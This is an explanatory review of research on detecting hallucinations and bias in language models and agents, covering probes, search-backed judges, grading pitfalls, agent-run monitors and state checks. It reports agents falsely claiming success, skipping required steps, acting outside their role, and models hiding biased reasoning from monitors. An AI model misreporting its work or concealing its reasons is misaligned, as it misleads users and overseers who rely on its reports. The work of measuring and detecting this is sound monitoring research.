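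Other probes have transferred better. Obeso and colleagues' probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.86 on long medical answers from a dataset not used in training, and at least 0.84 on mathematics problems. Their training set of about 25,000 texts covered many subjects, which may have helped. Probes trained only on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained on trivia questions and tested on science questions, or the reverse, scored 0.86 to 0.92 on errors that varied. A deployer can't assume that a probe will transfer well or badly, and has to test it on labelled cases from its own service.

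Self-consistent errors are also harder for probes to detect, though probes can still detect some of them. Tan and colleagues' probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on these errors when training and test questions came from the same dataset. Passing the answer through a second model and adding a probe on that model's activations improved the scores by 0.01 to 0.08, but required running another model.

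Li and colleagues tested detection methods under common conditions. SAPLMA, a trained probe from 2023, scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on questions, between 0.86 and 0.93 on a tool-calling task, and only between 0.57 and 0.67 on summaries. Trained probes had the highest scores in many parts of the comparison, but each was trained on part of the dataset its test came from. Several other methods that read activations did no better than those using text or word probabilities.

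### Searching the web

A judge with web access can check a claim against evidence that the answering model never saw. This makes it suited to catching confident misconceptions, which repeated sampling misses because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Two early examples, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), split an answer into small claims, retrieve evidence for each and decide whether the evidence supports it. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. A monitor could run these checks after the agent has finished, but would struggle to do so while the agent is still writing.

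Obeso and colleagues used a search-backed judge to label the training data for their probes, and they tested the judge separately. They paraphrased Wikipedia passages, inserted 904 factual errors into 100 samples, and ran Claude 4 Sonnet with web search on them. The judge found 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A human annotator who searched the web independently agreed with its labels in 84% of 50 cases. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%.

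If 50 of 1,000 details are fabricated, a judge with these error rates would flag about 40 of them along with 150 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. The test was also favourable in one respect, because the web has plenty of evidence on Wikipedia's subjects. Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as hallucinated if the judge found too little information about it, so true but obscure details would raise more false alarms. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and newer models may search and judge better.

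Some claims have no evidence on the web, such as a claim that a customer's refund reached her gift card. For other claims, a search may return nothing useful, or a page that contains the same mistake.

The judge's errors also affect the probes' scores, since its labels served as the correct answers in both training and testing. If the search missed an invented name and the probe flagged it, the test would count that correct flag as a false alarm.

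### How the marking of answers inflated detector scores

A detector's AUROC depends on how researchers decided which answers were wrong. Marking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies relied on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap developed to evaluate summaries. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated six detectors and found that using ROUGE had inflated many of their scores.

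The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer. Precision (P) is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the model's answer, and recall (R) is its length divided by the length of the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R). Following earlier work, the study marked an answer wrong if its score was below 0.3.

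In one of the study's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replied with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication, while the reference answer was just "1813". Only one word matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the score is 0.15, which the rule counts as wrong even though the answer is correct. In another example, the model answered "23 episodes" and the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and the score is 0.5, which the rule counts as correct even though the answer is wrong.

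Answers above 100 tokens consistently scored below the threshold, whether or not they were true. A detector could therefore look accurate simply because its score rose with length. EigenScore, which measures how much activations differ between repeated answers, correlated with answer length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

The researchers generated answers to about 11,600 questions from three datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They graded every answer with both ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer's meaning with the reference. The two methods gave very different accuracy scores. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% when graded by ROUGE and 39.0% when graded by GPT-4o-mini.

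The detectors' scores changed as well. This table gives average AUROCs over the three datasets when the prompt contained no example answers.

| Detector | Llama, marked by ROUGE | Llama, marked by judge | Mistral, marked by ROUGE | Mistral, marked by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
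| Length of one answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

When answers were marked with ROUGE, counting the words in a single answer outperformed all six detectors on both models. The researchers then repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

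Perplexity had the largest drop of the six detectors, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to the Google queries. *The Illusion of Progress* describes this as a fall of 45.9%, dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. Semantic entropy and perplexity both did slightly better on Llama when the judge, rather than ROUGE, marked the answers.

The study's introduction also overstates the case for length, describing simple length measures as rivalling or exceeding detectors like semantic entropy. When the judge marks the answers, semantic entropy has a higher average than the best length measure on both models, by about 0.02 when the prompt includes examples and 0.07 to 0.08 when it doesn't. Length does beat semantic entropy on some datasets, and it beats several weaker detectors on average. The best length measures also require repeated answers,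 so they save little computation.

GPT-4o-mini also makes marking errors. To check it, three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers. They confirmed as wrong 74% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had marked wrong, and 40% of those that ROUGE had. Each method found 96% of the true errors. The appendix says the two methods disagreed on all 200 answers, but then they could not both have found 96% of the errors. If the sample did favour disagreements, it exaggerates ROUGE's usual disadvantage.

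The remaining evidence for semantic entropy is modest. It was the most stable of the detectors, with average AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.77 across both models and both kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues later measured only 0.63 for semantic entropy on questions, compared with 0.76 for perplexity. Like the earlier study, they marked answers with GPT-4o-mini and tested Llama 3.1 8B, but they drew five samples per question instead of ten, and their questions included multiple-choice and reading tasks. The ranking of the two methods evidently depends on the set-up. This favours perplexity as a first choice where word probabilities are available, since it needs no extra answers.

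*The Illusion of Progress* did not test support checks or trained probes, so its findings are not direct evidence against them. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* examined whether probes merely measure length. Length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.610, far below that of the probes, and controlling for length changed the probes' scores by no more than 0.003.

### Which errors each method can catch

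The table below shows what a well-built detector using each method could catch in principle. It covers only written claims, but agents can also make errors in their tool calls, which the HaluCheck benchmark from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* includes.

| Error | Support check | Repeated sampling | Activation probe | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim missing from the supplied source | Yes | Only if the claim changes between answers | If trained on similar cases | Only if the claim is also false and concerns public facts |
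| A false statement copied from the source | No | No, if the model copies it every time | Doubtful, since the model is following its source | If other public evidence corrects it |
| An invented name, date or citation | If a source covers the subject | If the invention varies | Yes | Yes, though real but obscure details look similar |
| A misconception the model always repeats | If a source contradicts it | No | Sometimes | If the search finds accurate pages |
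| A false connection between real people, places or dates | If a source covers the connection | If the connection varies | Less reliably, if trained only on invented details | If the judge checks the connection as well as the names |
| A false claim about a private record | If the monitor receives the record | If the claim varies | Uncertain | No |

A deployer can combine methods to fill some of these gaps. Suppose a monitor runs a probe on everything and sends only the flagged details to a search-backed judge. Based on Obeso and colleagues' figures for the two detectors, and on the optimistic assumption that their errors are independent, the pair would catch about 29 of 50 fabricated details and wrongly flag 15 of 950 sound ones. The judge alone would catch 40 and wrongly flag 150. The pair avoids most of the searches and false alarms, but because the probe runs first, any fabrication it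 misses never reaches the judge.

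## Detecting hallucinations in an agent's run

An agent's final message can be a faithful summary of a run that went wrong much earlier. The agent may have planned from a false premise, put an invented value into a tool call or misread what a tool returned. A detector therefore has to check the message and also compare the instructions, tool calls and results with one another. Most of the detectors researchers have tested are LLM judges that read the whole record of the run. Others are small trained classifiers, fixed rules and direct checks of the database.

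### How one wrong value spreads

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* measured the damage a single error can do by comparing pairs of runs in which the same model did the same task with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In one run of each pair, the experiment replaced one argument of the agent's first tool call with a plausible wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The tool then returned the weather for Manchester, and the agent carried on.

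Altering a value in a tool call raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, and from 26.3% to 71.0% in the 376 pairs where the tools accepted every call in the altered run. Agents rarely recovered. The altered value turned a correct result into a wrong one in 286 pairs, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The models were fairly old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, so newer agents may recover more often.

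The temperature that the agent reports in such a run matches the tool result, so a check of the final message against that result would pass it. To catch the error, a monitor has to compare the city in the call with the city in the request. Three LLM judges compared each answer only with a short description of the task, and their majority vote measured a rise in errors of 2.5 percentage points instead of 22.

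In other runs, the evidence of a hallucination is a missing result. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026) reprints a multi-agent run from a simulated industrial plant. One agent downloaded a chiller's sensor data and another ran an anomaly detection tool on it. The tool returned an empty result, but a summarising agent told the user that it had found anomalies. That answer is plausible to anyone who does not see the empty result.

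Human reviewers in that study marked 70 hallucinations in tool calls, 58 in responses, 40 in the agents' reasoning and 11 in tool results. A monitor that received only the responses would therefore have no direct view of about two-thirds of them.

### LLM judges and planted errors

The HaluCheck benchmark tests whether judges can find planted errors. Qiu and colleagues altered one step of an agent run, then updated the later steps to keep the run coherent. In one example, a tool returned an author's ID as 5, but in the altered run the agent reported it as 8. The judge receives the conversation and the tool definitions. It must decide whether the run contains a hallucination and, if so, at which step the first one occurs.

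Judges may also answer "uncertain", which earns half a mark. Because half the cases contain an error, a judge would score 50% by flagging everything, flagging nothing or always answering "uncertain". The table shows the accuracy of five of the 14 models on text with planted factual errors and on agent runs.

| Model | English text | Chinese text | English runs | Chinese runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
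| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 84.4% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 63.1% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 68.6% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 59.5% | 70.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8% | 52.8% | 66.6% | 54.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in every column except English runs, where GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher. On Chinese runs, the other 13 models scored between 45.6% and 54.9%, which is close to chance.

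At least eight of the 14 models did better on English runs than on English text, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that runs are harder to judge. Their conclusion does hold for the two Gemini models. The models that did better on runs probably did so because the text test depends on knowledge. For example, to spot that a passage wrongly says Samsung televisions run the webOS operating system, a judge has to know which system Samsung uses, and small models know fewer such facts. A judge can find an error in a run by comparing parts of the record with each other.

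False alarms seem to account for most of the poor accuracy on runs. On average, the judge models flagged 76% to 86% of the altered runs, depending on how obvious the error was. With recall that high, accuracy can be near 50% only if the judges also flag most of the sound runs. On Chinese runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and HY3-Preview never answered "uncertain" and scored exactly 50%, the same score as a judge that flags every run.

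The gap between English and Chinese runs may not be due to language. The Chinese runs come from a different collection of dialogues, and their labels are less reliable. Human reviewers judged 92% of the planted errors valid in a sample of English runs, but only 84% in a sample of Chinese runs.

A more serious limitation is that accuracy on planted errors in runs barely predicts accuracy on natural ones. Qiu and colleagues tested the same 14 models on AgentHallu's 693 runs, in which any errors arose naturally. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.17, compared with 0.95 for English text. The correlation for recall was much higher, at 0.87. HaluCheck may therefore help a deployer choose a judge that finds many errors, but it is a poor guide to which judge will be most accurate overall.

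### What thinking, search and training add

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways of improving the judges. Letting five Qwen3 models reason before giving a verdict helped them find and correct factual errors in text. Giving them web search results generally helped more, but mainly with the weaker models. Both gains were on text, and a monitor could not use a web search to check, for instance, whether an agent used the right order number.

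Some evidence suggests that reasoning also helps detect hallucinations in runs. On the AgentHallu benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's F1 score from 51.8 to 58.6. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and this version averages the scores for flagged and unflagged runs.

The third method was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and 14B on sets of 5,000 HaluCheck examples, half with planted errors. Both models improved on unseen HaluCheck cases. On other researchers' benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but became worse on English text and on agent runs. They may have learned what HaluCheck's planted errors look like, which would help little with errors that arise in other ways. A deployer that trains a judge on artificial errors should therefore test it on real failures from its own service.

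### Finding the step where the error began

A monitor is more useful if it can identify the step that caused a failure, because the agent can then retry from that point. AgentHallu tests this ability on natural errors. Liu and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have led to the right final answer. In one of the benchmark's runs, an agent matched the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions in step 1, passed them to a Python script and got the wrong answer. Only step 1 counts as responsible, even though the error is present in every later step.

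One benchmark tested 13 models on 693 agent runs, which averaged 7.6 steps. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the responsible step in 41.1% of the runs that contained a hallucination, compared with 8.7% for guessing. The five proprietary models averaged 35.7% and the eight open ones 10.9%.

Results depended heavily on the kind of error. The proprietary models averaged 54.9% on reasoning errors but only 11.6% on tool-use errors, where guessing gives 7.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on tool-use errors, with 19.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these errors are hard to locate because the judge must track the environment's state after each call.

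Longer runs were also harder. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but in 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Showing the judge one step at a time, and stopping at the first one it flagged, raised GPT-5's overall result from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's best under the standard method, but used more than three times as many tokens. This set-up also resembles a monitor that follows a run as it happens.

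Deciding whether a run contained a hallucination at all was easier, though the scores were still low. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 70.6%. All eight open models were less accurate than a rule that flags every run, which would be right 63.9% of the time because 443 of the 693 runs contain a hallucination.

These scores do not reflect performance on ordinary traffic, because Liu and colleagues removed runs on which four LLM judges fully agreed, very short runs, and runs that ended without an answer. The four judges were also among the 13 models tested, so the benchmark was partly selected to be difficult for them. A deployed judge would process many more easy cases, but also far more sound runs that it could wrongly flag. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

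### Judges compared with human reviewers

The industrial audit by Badave and colleagues used less selective data. It covers 225 runs in which six model configurations worked on 42 maintenance tasks, such as retrieving sensor readings or writing work orders. An LLM judge and a human reviewer assessed each run. The reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run and found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 with complete labels.

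The judge flagged 141 of those 153 runs, a recall of 92%, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Its F1 score of 0.855 is only slightly better than the 0.812 it would get by flagging every run. If 50 of a service's 1,000 runs had hallucinations, this judge would flag about 46 of them and about 480 sound runs at the same error rates.

The judge also missed some kinds of hallucination much more often than others.

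| Kind of hallucination | Cases marked by reviewers | Cases the judge found |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural: skipping a required step, or claiming to have done it | 95 | 78 (82%) |
| Factual: contradicting the data | 65 | 50 (77%) |
| Scope: acting outside the agent's assigned role | 48 | 32 (67%) |
| Logical: drawing a conclusion that does not follow | 21 | 4 (19%) |
| Referential: referring to something that never appeared in the run | 17 | 3 (18%) |

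Detecting the last two kinds requires comparing steps that may be far apart in the record. Their percentages are rough because there are few cases of either, but the difference from the other three kinds is large.

Two features of the study probably favoured the judge. The judge received an expected answer for each task, which a monitor in real use would not have. The paper also describes the human review as blind, but the reviewers' files included the judge's verdicts, with an instruction to ignore them at first, so the verdicts may have influenced some reviewers.

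Badave and colleagues also trained three classifiers on their labelled runs, but these had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.69. A much simpler signal, a yes-or-no flag for whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified, had an AUROC of 0.908. Reviewers found hallucinations in 94% of the runs without the flag and 9% of those with it.

They suggest that monitors could use such flags to halt an agent during a run. However, the evaluation software sets the flag only after the run ends. The flag is effectively another assessment of the finished run, so its agreement with the reviewers does not show that anyone could have predicted the hallucination earlier.

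### Agents that falsely claim success

Advani looked for false successes, like the missing refund, in two sets of runs. The larger set has 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families did customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The smaller has 1,879 runs from AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated email, shopping, payment and other apps.

About 6% of all customer-service runs were false successes. Their share of failed runs ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. That model is trained to reason at length, but its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

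Advani tested five LLM judges on 295 customer-service runs, using five prompts. One prompt included a checklist, another told the judge to go through the run turn by turn, and others left out the closing message or all of the agent's text. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, had an AUROC of only 0.64 at separating false successes from true ones.

The judges appear to have taken confident closing messages as evidence of success. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with a claim of completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the outcome. A judge that relies on the closing message can easily identify failures that the agent admits, but it can't distinguish true successes from false ones, because both tend to end with confident messages.

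This can only be part of the explanation, because removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Supplying the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, raised Claude's score to only 0.63. The judges evidently also struggled to tell from the log whether the agent had made the right changes.

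Much simpler classifiers did better. They count the words and pairs of words in a run, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which combinations are typical of false success. On tasks outside their training data, they had an AUROC of about 0.83. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. One of the simple classifiers took about a millisecond per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

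Advani also compared how well the two methods choose runs for human review. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. In a service with 1,000 runs and 70 false successes, a reviewer using the classifier would check 100 runs, find 50 of the false successes and miss the other 20.

However, the 72% and 13% are not comparable, because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. Together with the reported precision, the two figures imply that about 45% of the runs in that test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect detector can find only 22% of them by flagging 10% of the runs. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the base rate. On the judges' test set, the classifier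 scored 0.83 and the best judge 0.64. The classifier was clearly better, but these results do not support the claim that it finds four to eight times as many false successes.

### How far the false-success results carry over

The AppWorld result measures something different, although it looks even stronger. AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani kept only runs that had failed, and called them false successes if the agent had written "success" and honest failures if it had written "fail". A classifier that received only the sequence of tool calls separated the two with an AUROC of 0.95. Many look-ups without a change to any record pointed to false success, while repeated attempts to place an order pointed to honest failure.

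A monitor can read the status the agent wrote, so it does not need a classifier for this. It needs to distinguish true claims of success from false ones, and this test could not measure that ability because it included no true successes.

The judges' best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld is misleading for the same reason. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always "no". A perfect judge would rate every run as a failure and score about 0.5.

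The customer-service labels have weaknesses too. Advani used text patterns to search the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "has been" or "successfully" and for admissions such as "I cannot". True successes did not have to match these patterns, so a classifier could gain an advantage by recognising the phrases that defined the label. Removing the classifier's 30 most useful features made almost no difference, and a version trained without the closing message still had an AUROC of 0.92. But both checks seem to have used an easier test, in which the same tasks could appear in training and test data.

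A failed run also shows only that the final state was wrong. If an agent issued one refund but forgot a second, its confident, partly true message would still count as a false success.

The classifiers transferred well to new models but poorly to new services. When Advani left one model family out of the training data, the average AUROC on that family was about 0.91. Training on airline runs and testing on retail runs, or the reverse, gave only 0.66 to 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new service, the simplest classifier improved to 0.83, but a more complex one got worse. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 scored 0.73 on the newer runs.

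Wording also affects the classifier. When GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success, the classifier relabeled only 10 of them as false successes.

The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The study does not show whether the much stronger models released since then have the same weakness.

### Rules over the tool log

A monitor that uses fixed rules needs no training data. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* withholds an answer after a second tool error or when the answer contains an unsupported number. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 33.5% of the answers and reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%.

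Most of that improvement came from giving fewer answers. Withholding a random 33.5% of answers would have brought the share down to 37.1%. The rule on tool errors was useful, since the same model got 85% of the tasks it stopped wrong when run without the monitor. The figure for the rule on unsupported numbers was only 24%, well below the overall error rate, partly because the rule mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented values.

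With three open-weight models, the monitor withheld 13% to 55% of answers, but these were no more likely to be wrong than the answers it let through. With Qwen2.5 7B, 30% of the answers it let through were correct, compared with 45% when the monitor was off.

These results relied on a simple word-matching test to decide which answers were wrong. A stricter check of the GPT-4o-mini runs removed the monitor's small advantage over chance. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. The unmonitored agent had got 100 of these wrong, whereas a random 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of this difference is due to chance variation between runs, but the result gives no support for using this monitor. It does not show that rules in general fail. A rule that a refund must go to the original payment method tests something a shop cares about, whereas an unmatched number is only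 a rough sign of a problem.

### Checking the state of the system

Checking what the agent changed is a more direct way to find a false success. For the kettle refund, this state check could work as follows.

1. Before the run, the monitor saves the order record and the list of refunds.
2. When the agent finishes, the monitor extracts the actions it claims to have taken, in this case a $60 refund to a gift card.
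3. It searches the payment database for a refund with that order number, amount and destination.
4. It compares the records before and after the run, and flags any claimed change that is missing and any change that nobody requested.

The stricter check in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* works in a similar way, but also compares the run with what the agent should have done. To pass, the agent must use the right tools with the right arguments, make exactly the right changes and give a final answer supported by the correct tool results. On 18 of 85 runs, the check's verdict differed from that of the majority of three human annotators, who had received only a short description of each task. Comparison with the correct tool results supported the check in 16 of these cases, and the other two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without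 running any tool.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under the word-matching test but only 5.6% under the full check. In 94% of those runs it executed no tool, usually because it wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the software ended the run before making the call. The software therefore partly caused the low score, but the customer would still have received an unsupported answer.

This accuracy depends on knowing the correct outcome. The tasks came from templates, so the researcher could write a program for each template that worked out what the agent should do. Even then, the benchmark's stored solutions contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks. The check could not handle another 146 tasks, in some cases because they used dates such as "tomorrow". Real customers do not write their requests from templates, so a shop usually can't work out the right outcome this way.

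The table compares what the methods can catch in principle when the kettle refund goes wrong.

| Failure | LLM judge | Trained classifier | Rules over the log | State check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent claims a refund but never called the payment tool | Yes, but it may accept the claim | Sometimes, in a familiar service | Yes, if a rule ties the claim to a call | Yes |
| The tool replies "accepted", but the payment later fails | No | No | No | Yes, once the failure is recorded |
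| The refund is for the wrong order | If it compares the request with the call | Unreliable | If a rule covers the case | Only if the monitor knows which order was meant |
| The agent invents a reason for the return | If it compares the reason with the conversation | Unreliable | Unlikely | No, since the database contains the invented reason |
| The agent invents a delivery time | If it notices that no tool gave one | Unreliable | If a rule traces such values to a tool result | No, since nothing in the database changed |

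State checks are therefore strongest where judges did badly in Advani's tests, but they are of little use for errors that leave no separate trace in the database. They can also be hard to run in a busy system. In the study's simulated calendar, many runs changed the same store at once, so the researcher could not recompute what the store should have contained and had to rely on the result the agent received.

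Someone other than the agent can also do the checking. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the simulated customer can inspect the state independently. Only 3% of failures there were false successes, compared with 45% or more in the airline and retail parts. Advani does not claim that the customer's access caused the difference, because telecom is the only part with such access and it had just 15 false successes.

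An agent can also break procedure and still reach the correct final state. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found violations of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. For example, an agent might skip a required identity check and still refund the right customer. A check of the final state would pass that run, so a business that cares how its agents reach a result also has to check the log.

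## What a single output can show about bias

An agent can follow every procedure, leave the database in the correct state and still treat people unfairly. The shop's agent might refund one customer's broken kettle at once but ask another customer for photographs first because of her name. Each run would pass a check of its log and the final database state.

People use the word "bias" for at least four different problems:

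- **Demeaning language** insults or belittles people because of their group, for example with a slur.
- **Stereotyped content** attributes a trait to a whole group, such as a claim that older customers cannot use apps.
- **Political slant** favours one side of a political dispute through opinion, loaded wording or omission.
- **Unequal treatment**, or group disparity, is a difference in how a system treats people of different groups, such as a gap in interview rates between equally qualified applicants.

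One text is often enough to identify demeaning language, a stereotype or political slant, because the evidence is in the wording. Unequal treatment is a difference in how people are treated, so it may not be visible in any single text.

A difference in treatment is also not necessarily unfair. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute in the input. One model they tested, QwQ-32B, slightly preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. Someone who knows the job has to judge whether that preference is legitimate.

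### Why one rejection cannot prove unequal treatment

Suppose a hiring agent politely rejects an applicant and gives sensible reasons. The argument that this output cannot establish unequal treatment has four steps.

1. The applicant suffered unequal treatment if the decision would have been different had he belonged to another group, with everything else relevant unchanged.
2. This is a claim about two decisions, the one the model made and the one it would have made for the other person.
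3. A monitor that receives one output has evidence of only the decision the model made.
4. That output is compatible with either answer in the other case, so it cannot settle the claim.

Suppose two models write the same rejection for a job applicant whose name suggests a man. One rejects everybody with his résumé, while the other rejects that résumé only when the name suggests a man. A detector that receives only the rejection has to return the same verdict for both models, so it must be wrong about whether one of them is biased. Giving it the résumé as well would not solve the problem. It might then find that the rejection was a mistake, but that would not show bias, because a model can make the same mistake about everyone with that résumé.

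*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reprints two answers from Claude 4 Sonnet that each look reasonable alone but reach opposite decisions on the same résumé. The model was screening applicants for IT jobs at Meta, and the prompt allowed 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants. When the applicant was named "Todd Baker", the model listed his strengths as over 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and leadership roles, but rejected him because his résumé had an outdated format and his experience was mostly in government and the military. When the applicant was named "Tamika Williams" and had female pronouns, the model raised similar concerns but described her skills as transferable and recommended an interview.

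Pairs like this came from a larger experiment. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns, so that each version suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant. Language models then decided whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

With simple prompts, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less. The gap grew when the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture. For Mistral Small 24B, it rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps across the study reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

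Asking for reasons did not reliably help. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no with Meta's description in the prompt. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain themselves first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

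Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' explanations for evidence of the bias, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never acknowledged demographic factors in those cases.

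With 63 cases, the true rate of such admissions could be as high as about 5%. Some of the 63 changes may also be random, since a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. The evidence of unequal treatment is the gap across all the résumés, so even the Baker and Williams pair would prove little alone. The instructions not to consider race or gender may have made the models less likely to mention either. The study covered one occupation, did not use detailed job descriptions and tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps it found may not match those in current hiring systems.

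### When the text gives the bias away

A single output can still show bias if the model states its reason. A monitor doesn't need a second case for comparison if a rejection cites the applicant's religion as the reason. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that models vary widely in how openly they discuss such factors. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. In one response, Grok wrote that an applicant was probably from an underrepresented minority, based on her name.

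However, what a model says about a factor does not prove whether that factor changed the decision. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in her favour for university admission, but in loan cases it called such details irrelevant, though they may still have affected the decision.

Openly stated bias is easy to find. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain attributes. In 40 tests they told the model to state the bias in its reasoning, and a language model that read the reasoning detected it every time. In another 40 they told it to hide the bias. They detected 34 of those, but only by comparing its decisions on altered versions of the same applications.

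Models often leave biases that nobody planted unstated too. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where this detail changed the decision, so a monitor reading the reasoning would have found no direct evidence of bias in the rest. Such a statement is useful when it appears, but its absence is not evidence that the model treated applicants equally.

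The text may also contain a proxy, a detail that stands in for the group. Karvonen and Marks tested proxies by removing the names from résumés and adding membership of a college alumni network. The colleges were either Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students. Open models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges.

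A monitor could detect that a rejection refers to a college, but the college might matter for other reasons, such as its prestige or region. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge this problem. Their best evidence that race mattered came from changing the models' activations. In a separate dataset, they compared the average activations for Black and white people to find a direction associated with race. They then moved each résumé's activations to the midpoint along that direction, and the gap shrank. This evidence also depends on comparing decisions on the same résumés with and without the change.

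Activations might still give some evidence of bias during a single run. In exploratory work, Karvonen and Marks found signs that race and gender affected the models' internal processing even when the written reasoning omitted them, though they tested too few models to draw firm conclusions. A monitor needs more than one output to establish unequal treatment. It can either rerun cases with group details changed or collect statistics over many decisions.

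### How detectors of biased text work

Detectors of demeaning or stereotyped text are mostly trained classifiers, LLM judges or guard models. A guard model is a language model further trained to apply a safety policy. For example, Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe" and one of 14 categories of harm. Google's ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text violates a written rule.

All three can mistake mentioning a prejudice for endorsing it. They may flag a customer's complaint that a courier called her a slur. They may also flag a sentence that rejects a stereotype, because such a sentence usually has to name it. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) calls these false alarms "over-fairness".

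BiasGuard is a model with 14 billion parameters that reasons through written rules before it gives a verdict.

1. It identifies the group in the text and the behaviour or trait attributed to it.
2. It compares the text with definitions of bias.
3. It works out whether the sentence asserts the idea, reports someone else's view, uses sarcasm or denies the idea.
4. It applies seven rules, for example on overgeneralisation and missing evidence. One rule warns against flagging a text that criticises a prejudice.
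5. It answers yes or no, with a confidence score.

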